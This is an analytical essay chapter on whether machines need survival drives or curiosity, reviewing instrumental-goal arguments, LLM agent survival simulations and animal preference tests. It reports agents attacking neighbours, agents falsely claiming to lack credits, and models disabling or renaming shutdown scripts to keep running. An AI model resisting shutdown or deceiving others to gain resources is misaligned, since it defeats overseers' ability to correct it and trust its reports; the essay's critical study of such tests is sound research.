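Most of the agents described so far looked after themselves because a reward, an inherited network or a designer's rule pushed them to. A planner could instead protect itself by working out that it can't finish its job if it breaks. If that reasoning is enough, a machine could survive very well without anything like hunger or fear.

### Fetching coffee without fear

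Stephen Omohundro made the general argument in a 2008 paper, *The Basic AI Drives*. The computer scientist Stuart Russell later illustrated it with a robot that has to fetch coffee and can't do so if it's dead. *Humans evolved to be selfish, aggressive, and greedy*, a web page about AI risk from If Anyone Builds It, adds a street that the robot has to cross on the way.

Suppose a robot crossing a road to fetch coffee gets 1 point if the coffee arrives and none for its own safety. If it crosses at once, it has a 10% chance of being hit by a truck, so that plan is worth 0.9 points on average. If it waits for a gap, the risk falls to 0.1% and the plan is worth 0.999. The robot waits, although its goal doesn't include survival. It would wait for the same reason if it were fetching tea or a library book, so the argument applies to almost any goal.

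Most of what Omohundro called drives would count here as instrumental goals, because the robot protects itself only so that it can deliver the coffee. Once it has done that, and if it has no other job, it has no reason to avoid a truck. It also has less reason to be careful if another robot can replace it. Suppose that waiting loses 0.01 points because the coffee gets cold, and that a second robot will fetch the coffee with a 95% chance of success if the first one is destroyed. Crossing at once is now worth 0.995 points and waiting about 0.99, so the robot crosses at once, whereas an animal would still avoid the truck even if it had a sibling at home.

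*A mind needn’t be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity*, an online post, argues that an AI's survival wouldn't prove that it had anything like an instinct. Human brains rely on instincts to survive, but a machine might survive by reasoning about dangers such as trucks. The post does not claim that an AI will have nothing like an instinct.

In *What Does AI Want?*, Maarten Boudry objects that "goal" means two different things. The goals of evolved creatures are bundles of drives that hold in every context and come with a sense of self. He argues that most stories about AI domination assume AI systems have goals of this kind. This is a good objection to expecting a selfish or ambitious machine. It barely weakens the coffee argument, because the robot needs its goal only for as long as it takes to cross the road. But it matters for systems that get a new goal with every set of instructions,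 since their reasons for staying intact may change just as often.

### Exploring without curiosity

The same post makes a parallel argument about curiosity. People use the word to mean the pleasure of finding things out, the evolved drive to do so, or useful behaviour such as noticing a surprise and working on it until it makes sense. A machine that has to learn about the world needs the behaviour, but it doesn't follow that the machine needs the drive or would enjoy anything.

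For example, suppose a delivery robot doesn't know whether the lift works. Checking takes one minute, and a working lift would save five. If the lift has a 50% chance of working, checking saves an average of 1.5 minutes, so the robot checks. If the chance is only 10%, checking loses half a minute on average, so it takes the ramp. Oudeyer's robot dog, which earned rewards for learning, might have kept experimenting with the lift's buttons even when this saved no time.

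A reader's comment under the post goes further, arguing that a kitten has to play at pouncing because it can't inherit what its mother's brain has learned, whereas engineers can copy a trained network into every new robot cat. Robots that pool their experience may not need much curiosity either. If 1,000 robots each had one charger with a 1% chance of breaking per day, about ten chargers would break on the first day, and the other 990 robots could learn from this to look for a spare. Individual robots could even explore by following one guess until they succeeded or wrecked themselves, as long as the others got the data.

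### When planning takes too long

Another reader replied that a superintelligent planner could work out when to explore, but that a machine must first learn to plan that well. While it is learning, curiosity gives it feedback that its main reward doesn't, much as a penalty for thirst helped the hungry-thirsty agent. A machine might therefore acquire drives while it is learning and keep them after it no longer needs them. This seems to be the best reason to expect drives in a capable machine, although it depends on how engineers train it. A fleet of machines that share their experience would need less of this extra feedback.

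Even a good planner can run out of time. If a truck will hit a robot in one second and the robot needs two seconds to compare two routes, the comparison is useless. A crude built-in rule that stops the robot whenever something large approaches would do better, though it would cause some false alarms.

Planning uses energy as well, so an agent that has to obtain its own energy can't reason about everything. *The Energy Society* illustrates this with language-model agents that use energy for every token (a word or piece of a word) they generate, with larger models using more. The agents gain energy by completing jobs or receiving donations, and shut down when they have none left. Agents with smaller models were unexpectedly resilient when resources were scarce. They also used less energy per token, so this doesn't show that reasoning less is a better strategy.

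When Sharrock and colleagues tested language models on a robot, the AI at first drove it down stairs. It began to avoid them after the researchers explained that it was a wheeled robot, so it could reason about protecting its body only once it knew what sort of body it had. Even then it often couldn't tell stairs from ramps. When it approached some stairs to take a picture and warn the staff, it drove off the edge. A sensor that cut the motors at a drop would probably have helped more than a stronger wish to survive.

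That sensor would provide a reflex rather than a drive, because it would work the same way every time. The need to recharge builds slowly, so a planner has plenty of time to read its battery gauge and decide when to leave for the charger. The argument from limited time therefore supports built-in responses to sudden danger much better than it supports artificial hunger.

### Leaving survival out of the instructions

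Language models can plan, so researchers have tested whether they protect themselves without being asked to. The most detailed test is *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, by Atsushi Masumori and Takashi Ikegami. They put agents on a grid of 30 by 30 squares. An agent uses 2 units of energy to move, 1 to stand still and 150 to reproduce, and it gains 50 by walking onto a food source. An agent that runs out of energy dies. Agents can also give energy to a neighbour, or kill a neighbour and take its energy.

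In the basic version, the researchers gave the agents no goal, but told them that they could "die" and could "attack and kill" others, showed them how many steps they had survived, and asked for their thoughts and feelings at every step. In preliminary tests, milder words for attacking gave similar results. Masumori and Ikegami don't report a version that didn't mention dying, so the instructions were always a little like the start of a survival story.

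In one experiment, GPT-4o-mini agents could reproduce but not attack or share, and their numbers grew exponentially. Masumori and Ikegami suggest that the agents had an intrinsic drive to reproduce. That seems a lot to infer from agents that chose each action from a list of six that included "reproduce". If anything, reproducing counts against a survival goal, because the energy used for one offspring would have kept an agent alive for 150 steps if it had stood still.

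The researchers then put two agents next to each other with 20 units of energy each and no food anywhere. In a second version, they added one sentence telling the agents they were players in a simulation game. In a separate test, they asked a single agent to fetch treasure from the north within 20 steps. It could take a safe route or go through poison, and they warned it that it would "die soon" if it stepped on the poison.

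| Model | Attacked | Attacked, game version | Obeyed, safe route | Obeyed, poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83.3% | 16.7% | 100% | 33.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 0% | 50% | 33.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0% | 0% | 100% | 33.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 0% | 100% | 33.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 50% | 100% | 100% |
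| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% | 100% | 83.3% |

Masumori and Ikegami don't state the number of runs, but it was almost certainly six per model and version, because every percentage is a multiple of one sixth and the standard deviations are consistent with six runs. For instance, GPT-4.1-mini averaged 2.83 gifts of energy per run in the game version, with a standard deviation of 6.94. One run with 17 gifts and five with none would give those figures.

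GPT-4o attacked in five runs out of six, but in only one out of six when told it was playing a game. If the extra sentence made no difference, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about 8% of the time. The models are also old, all dating from 2024 or the first half of 2025.

Five of the eight models never attacked. Claude 3.5 Haiku gave energy away in five of its six runs, and in all six runs of the game version. Many pairs looked for food together until both starved. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the smaller of the two Gemini models, attacked as often as Gemini 2.5 Pro, while GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 never attacked. These results don't support Masumori and Ikegami's claim in their introduction that aggression appeared only in larger models.

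Some researchers regard GPT-4o's attacks as a sign of a genuine survival instinct, because the model mostly stopped attacking when it was only playing a game. This is possible, but the energy rules were the same in both versions, and neither put the model itself at risk. The attacks also did little for survival, since killing the neighbour could at most have raised an agent's remaining time from about 20 steps to about 40. One agent announced its attack with "Apologies, but I need energy to survive", so the model may have been imitating dialogue from fiction.

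In the poison test, a refusal could come from fear of death or from ordinary planning. Models that obeyed got about 7 squares north on average, compared with 13 or 14 on the safe route, which suggests that the poison killed them before they reached the treasure. An agent that expected this had no reason to go in, whether or not it cared about living, because a dead agent can't collect treasure. An agent that expected to reach the treasure first had a reason to go in, but the word "soon" is too vague to show which expectation was right.

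GPT-4o-mini's low score mostly reflects a lack of competence. Even on the safe route, it obeyed in only half of its runs, and about nine of its moves were indecisive.

### Telling agents to live

Later simulations often make survival an explicit goal. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) describes a virtual town where ten language-model agents lived for 15 days. The town was run in five versions. In four, all the agents used the same model, and the fifth used a mixture. Each agent's energy fell constantly, and recharging it required credits. Agents could earn credits from their peers by pitching their achievements, receive them as gifts or steal them.

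Each agent received a system prompt, or standing instructions, with a warning in capitals that it would die if its energy reached 0%. The prompt also included living, exploring and thriving in the agent's "ultimate goal", among other things. Because the agents were given a survival goal, the experiment shows what different models do with one but can't show whether one appears by itself.

| Models in the town | Alive after 15 days | Crimes |
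|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 of 10 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 of 10 | 683 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 of 10 | 183 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 of 10 | 2 |
| Mixture of all four | 3 of 10 | 237 or 352 |

The crime totals come from *Emergence World*, Emergence AI's web page about the study. It lists 352 crimes for the mixed town, but a breakdown in the paper adds up to 237. Each town's figures come from one representative run, though the researchers say that repeated runs had similar results. They chose cheaper models rather than each company's best.

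Live Science's *AI agents resorted to crime and self-destruction to survive* presented the results to the public in September 2026. It is doubtful that the agents committed crimes to survive, as the headline suggests. All ten agents survived in both the most law-abiding town and the most criminal one, while Grok's agents died within about four days despite their violence. In the paper's breakdown of the mixed town, only 24 of the 237 crimes were thefts, which could pay for energy directly, and the rest were arson and violence.

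The designers also gave the agents reasons to be violent. They gave each agent a need for "influence" and listed punching among the ways to replenish it, while noting that physical violence was criminal. They instructed the "conflict mediator" to create conflict, including by physical confrontation. Rules against violence and theft applied to every agent, but one that punched a neighbour was arguably doing what part of its instructions suggested.

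The instructions for GPT-5-mini's agents included their current energy level, a label for how urgent it was, and an emergency warning when it was critically low. In effect, the designers had written hunger into the instructions. The agents still failed to do what was necessary to survive and all died within seven days, so the written hunger didn't work as a drive.

In the peaceful Claude town, agents repeatedly told their neighbours that they had no credits and would shut down, even though, according to the records, they had some. Akkil and colleagues confirmed 18 such cases, more than in any other town. These false claims may simply have been an easy way to get more credits rather than an attempt at self-preservation, since an agent with credits to spare was in no immediate danger.

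Another agent, Mira, cast the deciding vote for its own removal despite being instructed to live. According to Emergence AI, Mira described this in its diary as "the only remaining act of agency that preserves coherence".

Other 2026 studies also make survival hard for agents to ignore. *TerraLingua* (2026) tells each agent how much energy and lifetime it has left. In one exchange, an agent took energy from another, the second took some back and called it self-defence, and the first started a log of their thefts from each other. The first agent then backed off, while the second kept watching for further hostility. This is recognisable as a quarrel, but we can't determine its cause from a record of one exchange.

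*Survive at All Costs* (2026) has models choose between two strategies under pressure. It asks for "superficial" thoughts to show to users and "true inner thoughts" that nobody will know, each with its own final choice. It counts self-preservation if either choice includes an action that would keep the model running. This test makes it easy to find a survival instinct. Asking for secret thoughts invites the model to write a character with something to hide, and a model that stayed running only to finish its job would count as having a survival instinct.

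### A real robot with a failing battery

In one test, Sharrock and colleagues offered to fix a robot's charger in return for confidential information, but the published messages don't show the low battery affecting either model's decision. In both exchanges, a person asks the robot to go to a colleague's desk and describe what it sees, and neither model's reply mentions a repair. GPT-5 gave the laptop's location after the person offered to come and close it. It added that it would wait two minutes and then go to the dock to recharge, as if the charger worked.

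The models were also not very good at the robot's ordinary job. The best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, completed 40% of the tasks, compared with 95% for people driving the same robot remotely. A version of Gemini that Google had trained for robots completed 27%. These are 2025 results with five attempts at each task, and newer models may well do better. But when a robot often misunderstands what is in front of it, a careless answer about a laptop is weak evidence of how much it values its battery.

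### Three explanations

Some language models have also resisted shutdown in tests. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (Chin, 2026) attributes this resistance to the pursuit of goals rather than to a survival instinct. This is the coffee argument applied to software. Self-protection in a language model has at least two other explanations.

One possible explanation is imitation. People who write about hunger and danger usually want to live, and Masumori and Ikegami propose that models absorb ways of reasoning about survival from such writing. Amanda Gefter argues in her Quanta Magazine essay *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) that stories about AI developing a will to survive reveal more about people than about language models. The two ideas are compatible, since a model trained on those stories can also continue them.

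The other possibility is that training has given the model a lasting goal of staying in operation, whatever its current task. The goal could have started as imitation, or as a habit that helped the model complete tasks during training. It would be closer to an animal's wish to live than planning or imitation is.

All three can produce the same act of self-protection, but they make different predictions when an experimenter changes something else.

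| Change | Planning towards the task | Imitation of human writing | Trained-in goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describe the same situation in different words | Little change, if the task and the risks stay the same | Behaviour follows the kind of story that the words suggest | Little change, if the model still thinks its operation is at stake |
| Let the task succeed even if the agent is destroyed | The agent stops protecting itself | Depends on what a character in that story would do | The agent still looks for a way to stay intact |
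| Rank an order above staying intact | The agent accepts destruction if that fulfils the order | Depends on whether the order suggests an obedient character | The agent resists, or gives way only partly |

GPT-4o's change of behaviour in the game version fits the imitation explanation best. Planning doesn't easily explain the original version either, because the agents had no task that required them to stay alive. But a model could have assumed that survival was the goal, then dropped that assumption when the researchers mentioned a game. With six runs in each version, the change could also be due to chance.

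Judged by its attacks alone, Gemini 2.5 Pro is a better candidate for a trained-in survival goal, since it attacked in half its runs in both versions. But when the researchers sent it for treasure, it walked into the poison in all six runs, with fewer than two hesitant moves on average. A survival goal strong enough to make it attack should have made it hesitate more. It seems more likely that the model did whatever the situation appeared to call for, and followed an explicit instruction when it was given one.

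The deaths of GPT-5-mini's agents are evidence against a strong survival goal in that model, unless the agents had such a goal and were too disorganised to achieve it. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), a review of the wider research, found only two studies of self-preservation to assess, both of which used conspicuous, immediate threats. It concludes that these studies can't yet distinguish instrumental self-preservation from simpler patterns of behaviour that the scenario itself triggers.

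A better experiment would vary the wording, the task and the priority of instructions separately, using the same model each time. For example, researchers could ask a cheap robot for a photograph it can take only while falling down a stairwell. They would tell it that the picture will be sent before it lands and that it has no later jobs. A robot that protected itself only to complete its task would drive over the edge. One that had learned self-preservation as a goal in training would look for another way to get the picture, or refuse, even after being told that the photograph mattered more than the robot. One that was imitating human behaviour would choose differently depending on whether the request read like a maintenance form or a farewell scene.

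They would also need more than six runs of each version. If GPT-4o had attacked at the same rates over 12 runs of each, the probability of a gap this large arising by chance would have fallen from about 8% to 0.3%.

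## Are these preferences, or only behaviour that looks like them?

A machine that keeps choosing the same thing may prefer it, or it may be stuck in a habit. A choice counts as a preference only if it withstands disturbance but can still change with experience. Animal researchers have tests that help distinguish the two, and some would work on robots. Philosophers disagree about whether a machine that passed these tests would prefer anything, since it doesn't have to keep itself alive as an animal does.

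### An agent that sticks to one light

In *Toward Spinozist Robotics*, Iizuka and Di Paolo (2007) gave a simulated wheeled robot two kinds of light to approach, A and B. Neither light supplied anything the robot needed. Its controller had ten artificial neurons, of which four received light readings, two drove the wheels, and four connected the rest.

Each connecting neuron fired at a rate between 0 and 1 and had two stable regions, from 0.15 to 0.4 and from 0.6 to 0.85. Its incoming connections stayed the same while the rate was within either region, and otherwise changed to bring the rate back into one. At 0.45, for example, they weakened until the rate fell to 0.4, and at 0.55 they strengthened until it reached 0.6. Ashby's homeostat worked on a similar principle, but tried its new settings at random.

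The researchers assigned one region of each connecting neuron to light A and the other to light B, then evolved controllers with this score:

score = (progress towards the target light + share of time spent near it) × neural match

The neural match was higher when neurons fired in the region for the target light. An agent that reached the light and spent 60% of its time there would score 1.28 with a match of 0.8, but 0.32 with a match of 0.2. When both lights were present during evolution, the target shone steadily and the other blinked.

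Iizuka and Di Paolo then made both lights steady, so that nothing indicated which one to approach, and presented 100 pairs in a row. After some wandering at first, the agent went to one of the lights every time and changed its choice only four times. When the researchers switched off the rewiring before one of these changes would have happened, the agent kept its current choice for the rest of the run.

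### Commitment

Iizuka and Di Paolo define a preference as the strength of an agent's commitment to a choice. They measure it by how well the choice withstands disturbance, and treat how often the agent makes the choice as secondary. By this measure, someone who visits the same café every day may have no preference for it if no other is open. They do have one if they walk past three others in the rain to get there.

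They tested the agent's commitment at the fiftieth pair, when it was heading for A and would normally have taken about 750 time steps to get there. If they swapped the lights early, it turned and went to A in its new position. If they swapped them after step 350, it was so close to B's new position that it stayed there.

In another test, the researchers removed A. Evolution had favoured agents that approached any single light, but this one usually ignored B. It could apparently detect a light in B's position, because it reached A when they put A there and removed B.

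The agent's commitment also varied over time. The researchers restored it to its state at several points in the run and tested it with the lights at different angles. In its state at the 20th pair, it went to B for almost any position of the lights, and in its state at the 50th, it nearly always went to A. At the 25th and 95th, its choice depended on where the lights were. Over many runs, it switched an average of 1.16 times per 100 pairs, but only 0.25 times when each new pair appeared in the same position relative to its body.

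Iizuka and Di Paolo use these results to object to robots with a "motivation" module, such as Kismet. The designer of such a robot chooses a variable to represent each motivation. No variable in the two-light agent represents a preference for A. Its connections affect which light it approaches, and approaching a light affects whether its connections change. The researchers conclude that a preference has no location inside an agent, and that no model can capture it by reducing it to an internal variable.

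That conclusion is too strong. The experiment shows that a lasting choice doesn't need a motivation variable. The researchers didn't test a robot with a motivation module in the same way, so they can't rule out that such a variable could also produce a lasting choice. They also chose the stable regions themselves and bred the agents to link each region to a light. They acknowledge that this severely limits the agent's autonomy and suggest that a future agent could form its own stable regions.

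Iizuka and Di Paolo analysed only one successful agent, partly because agents that linked the lights to the regions were hard to evolve. They accept that it can't appreciate the value of a choice. This is a serious gap, because an agent that commits to a choice can look a lot like one that is stuck. Infants of 7 to 12 months often look for a toy where they found it before, even after watching someone hide it elsewhere. According to Iizuka and Di Paolo, a controller with the same two-region design reproduces this error.

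### When the food is no longer worth having

Outcome devaluation is the standard way to tell a habit from behaviour directed at a goal. In a typical experiment, a rat learns to press a lever for food pellets. The experimenter then makes the pellets less attractive by letting the rat eat its fill of them or by making it ill after it eats them. Finally, the experimenter gives the lever back, but pressing it no longer produces pellets.

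If the rat presses less than before, it is taking into account what the pellets are worth now. If it presses just as much, it is probably acting out of habit. The experimenter withholds the pellets during the test because otherwise the rat could learn from their taste that pressing was no longer worthwhile.

*Model-based and model-free Pavlovian reward learning* (Dayan and Berridge, 2014) explains the difference by what the animal stores. A model-free learner stores how well an action has turned out in the past. If pressing a lever has a stored value of 0.8, that value stays at 0.8 when the pellets become worthless, and falls only after the learner presses again and gets a result worth less than 0.8. A model-based learner stores what the action leads to, so it can work out that there is no reason to press once the pellets are worthless.

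Model-free learning is faster because a stored value is available immediately. Animals seem to use both methods, so the same rat may pass the test on one task and fail it on another.

### Wanting salt for the first time

The salty-lever experiment described earlier tests the reverse case, in which something bad becomes good. Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, also trained their rats with a second lever that predicted sugar water and a third that predicted nothing. Once the rats were short of sodium, they pressed the salt lever over 1,000% more than on any previous day, but treated the other two levers as before. After their sodium level recovered, the salt lever attracted them much less, although they hadn't tasted the very salty water again in the meantime.

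A model-free learner could not have done this, because all its experience of the lever would have been bad. The rats must have remembered both that the lever meant salt and that it was unpleasant. Wild elephants in Kenya may do something similar. After chewing salty rocks in a volcanic cave, they reportedly follow the smell of the volcano's smoke back to find more.

Robinson and Berridge describe the change with an equation from Zhang, Berridge and colleagues (2009), in *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*. Leaving aside later events, it is:

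attraction of the cue = learned value + ln κ

Here κ represents the relevant state of the body and brain. When κ is 1, ln κ is 0 and the salt lever keeps its learned value, say −2. If sodium depletion raises κ to 150, ln κ is about 5 and the salt lever's attraction rises to +3. The control lever did not become more attractive, so κ must apply only to cues associated with salt.

A single internal variable captures the reversal quite well, which is some evidence against Iizuka and Di Paolo's view. But that variable doesn't produce the preference by itself. Robinson and Berridge found that activity in the brain's reward areas rose most when rats were short of sodium and also saw the salt lever. The Nao's motivation formula similarly multiplies a bodily deficit by a cue.

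The experiment is an important but limited test of preference because pressing the lever had never produced salt. The rats were responding to a signal rather than choosing a way to get salt. In some earlier experiments, sodium-depleted rats did not perform an action that had previously produced salt until they had tasted salt while depleted. It would be unfair to deny that a robot has preferences because it fails a test that rats have also failed.

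### Which machines would pass?

In *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* (2023), Duriez, Bergerot and colleagues came close to running the salt test on artificial agents. They rewarded simulated rats for moving their sodium level towards a set point, and the rats learned to drink sodium solutions in preference to potassium ones, as real rats do. But the simulated rats began these trials short of sodium and learned by drinking, whereas Robinson and Berridge's rats changed their behaviour before they had tasted salt while short of sodium.

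As designed, Duriez and colleagues' agents would probably fail. Suppose an agent's sodium level is at its set point of 1.0 and each drink adds 0.2. If drive is the plain distance from the set point, drinking gives a reward of −0.2, and the agent learns to avoid it. If its level then drops to 0.4, another drink would give a reward of +0.2, but the agent's choice still depends on the stored value of −0.2. It would have to drink by chance before it could start to learn that salt was now good.

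The agent already stores an estimate of how much sodium a taste supplies. If it used that estimate and its current sodium level to calculate the value of each drink before choosing, it would approach the salt immediately. *Modeling the effects of motivation on choice and learning* describes a model of the brain in which the body's state also changes the value of salt.

The robots and simulated bodies in the earlier experiments did not take either test in the form used with animals, so the table gives predictions based on how these systems work.

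| Agent | The goal loses its value | A new need makes a disliked cue useful |
|---|---|---|
| Iizuka and Di Paolo's agent | Not testable, because the lights supply nothing | Not testable, because it has no needs |
| Floreano and Mondada's Khepera | Avoids the charger when full, but keeps returning if the charger stops working | Fails, because it can't learn about cues |
| Yoshida's foragers, with learning switched off | Stop eating when full, but keep collecting a colour whose contents have changed | Fail, because they can't learn about a new need |
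| Duriez and colleagues' agents | Must drink again to find out | Must drink again to find out |
| A planner with an accurate model | Passes | Passes, if it knows what the new need requires |

The Khepera and the foragers can respond to being full because full batteries or stomachs occurred while they evolved or trained. Changing what the charger or the food does is a harder test, because nothing in their evolution or training prepared them for it.

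A planner would pass these tests most easily, although it may have no drives. A language model might pass by recalling what it had read about rats and salt. The tests distinguish habits from goal-directed choices well, but they don't show whether the agent wants something for its own sake or only as a means to another goal.

The commitment test helps with that second question. GPT-4o mostly stopped attacking its neighbour after researchers added one sentence about a game. If that difference was not due to chance, any preference the model had for survival was weak by Iizuka and Di Paolo's measure.

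### What else might a preference require?

The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that people can understand a system by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, an approach he called the intentional stance. He held that if this approach reliably predicts what the system will do, there is no further question about whether it really has beliefs and desires. On this view, the Khepera wants to recharge when its battery is low, because that description predicts its route from several starting points. But the description fails when obstacles are in the way. The same kind of description predicts a rat's behaviour even in a bodily state it has never experienced, so the rat's desire is much more robust.

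Functionalists identify a mental state by its causes and effects, including its effects on other mental states. Suppose two robots turn left towards a charger. One has a high stored value for turning left, and the other has worked out that left leads to the charger and that its battery is low. They behave alike until the charger moves. A functionalist could say that only the second robot wants to recharge, whether its controller is made of neurons or silicon. Functionalism doesn't require a separate motivation module, because the state that plays this role could be spread across the whole controller.

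Enactivists think both views leave out why anything matters to the agent. The philosopher Hans Jonas argued that a living thing has a stake in what happens because it exists only as long as it keeps taking in and transforming matter. Enactivists call this condition precariousness, meaning that a system falls apart unless its own activity keeps rebuilding it. Ezequiel Di Paolo added that the system must also be able to sense when it is nearing the limits of what it can survive and act to stay within them. Xabier Barandiaran has extended the idea to habits, which can fade if the agent stops acting on them.

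### Staying on and staying alive

The psychologist and neuroscientist Peter Marshall describes shutdown tests on AI models in a 2026 essay for The Conversation, reported by the Romanian news site Digi24. While the models were solving simple maths problems, researchers warned them that their computing environment would shut down if they went on to the next problem. Some models moved or renamed the shutdown script, or replaced it with something harmless, and carried on.

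Marshall compares this to a rabbit running from a fox. Even when nothing is chasing it, the rabbit constantly digests food, repairs tissue and fights infection. Its gut lining absorbs the food that its body uses to replace that lining every few days. Staying alive consists of this activity for the rabbit. An AI model that blocks a shutdown stays on, but its activity doesn't rebuild the hardware it runs on. Being switched off also isn't the same as dying, because someone can switch the model back on.

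He attributes the resistance to the unfinished task but accepts that the evidence is mixed. In one experiment, models stopped resisting when researchers told them that allowing the shutdown took priority, but in a much larger one, some resistance remained. Stuart Russell interprets such tests differently. He says that models trained to imitate people have acquired a strong instinct for self-preservation, according to Hindustan Times' *AI that learns from humans is picking up our survival instinct*. Marshall's comparison doesn't rule this out, because a model could learn to act like something that wants to live without being alive.

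By contrast, the biologist and entrepreneur William Haseltine (2026) argues in *A New Form Of Life* that AI is already alive, because it meets his definition of life as reproduction, variation, selection and the use of energy. He answers the objection that AI depends on data centres by noting that viruses depend on cells and humans depend on the Earth.

This doesn't answer Marshall. A rabbit depends on grass, but it makes its own gut lining out of the grass, whereas a data centre needs people to replace its failed chips. Haseltine's definition also tells us little about motivation, because whether a population evolves is a separate question from whether an individual wants anything. The definition would arguably count the programs in Tierra as alive, though they had nothing like hunger. A sterile mule still gets hungry even though it can't reproduce.

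### Does a preference have to be biological?

The precariousness argument depends on the claims that things can matter only to a system that has to keep rebuilding itself, and that machines don't have to. The second claim is mostly true today but could stop being true. Wyder and colleagues' robots can already incorporate spare parts, though people control the robots. A robot that obtained its own energy, found replacement parts and fitted them would have a much greater stake in what it did.

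The first claim is harder to defend. Imagine an artificial rat whose body never wears out and runs on mains power. It has a sodium sensor, and its controller is organised like a real rat's brain and responds to low sodium in the same way. It would avoid the salt lever when its sodium was normal and rush to it when low. An enactivist could say that it had no preference, but would then be using "preference" to mean something that no test of choice could detect.

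Di Paolo has also used "preference" more loosely, writing with Iizuka of a minimal form of preference in an agent whose ten neurons would exist whatever it did. Precariousness alone isn't enough to produce a preference. A candle flame keeps itself going by melting the wax that feeds it, but it doesn't prefer wax to water.

Precariousness helps explain whose interests a preference serves. The artificial rat would come to no harm if it ignored salt. Its sodium level matters only because an engineer decided it should, whereas a real rat that never replaced its sodium would die. The argument therefore shows that current machines lack biological preferences, which are tied to keeping a body alive, but not that they can't have lasting choices that withstand disturbance and adjust when their value changes.

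### Why this doesn't settle feeling

Even a convincing preference would be weak evidence of feeling, because the tests measure only what an agent chooses. A small change to the program would make Duriez and colleagues' agents approach salt as soon as they first ran short of it, but it would be surprising if that change also made them enjoy the salt.

When the salt lever appeared, most of the rats also stuck out their tongues or licked their paws, as rats do when they taste something sweet. *Dissecting components of reward* (Berridge, Robinson and Aldridge, 2009) treats this "liking" as separate from "wanting" and from learning. But an engineer could program a robot to lick its lips as easily as to press a lever. These reactions are better evidence of pleasure in rats because their brains and evolutionary history are much like those of humans, who can report what they enjoy.

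A creature can also have feelings without showing any preference. A surgical patient who wakes up while paralysed may be in pain but unable to choose anything. Ciaunica (2026), in *Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice*, similarly imagines having to choose between an AI that begs not to be unplugged and a silent premature baby. The AI gives far more outward evidence of wanting to continue, but she argues that only the baby is conscious, because conscious experience requires a living body that produces itself.

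Ciaunica's argument depends on a theory she calls biological idealism, which holds that conscious experience is fundamental and that self-producing life is its necessary physical sign. A functionalist would reply that the right internal organisation is enough for consciousness, whatever it is made of. If the AI passed the salt test, Ciaunica could still call it a mimic, and the functionalist would still have to explain which kinds of organisation produce feeling.
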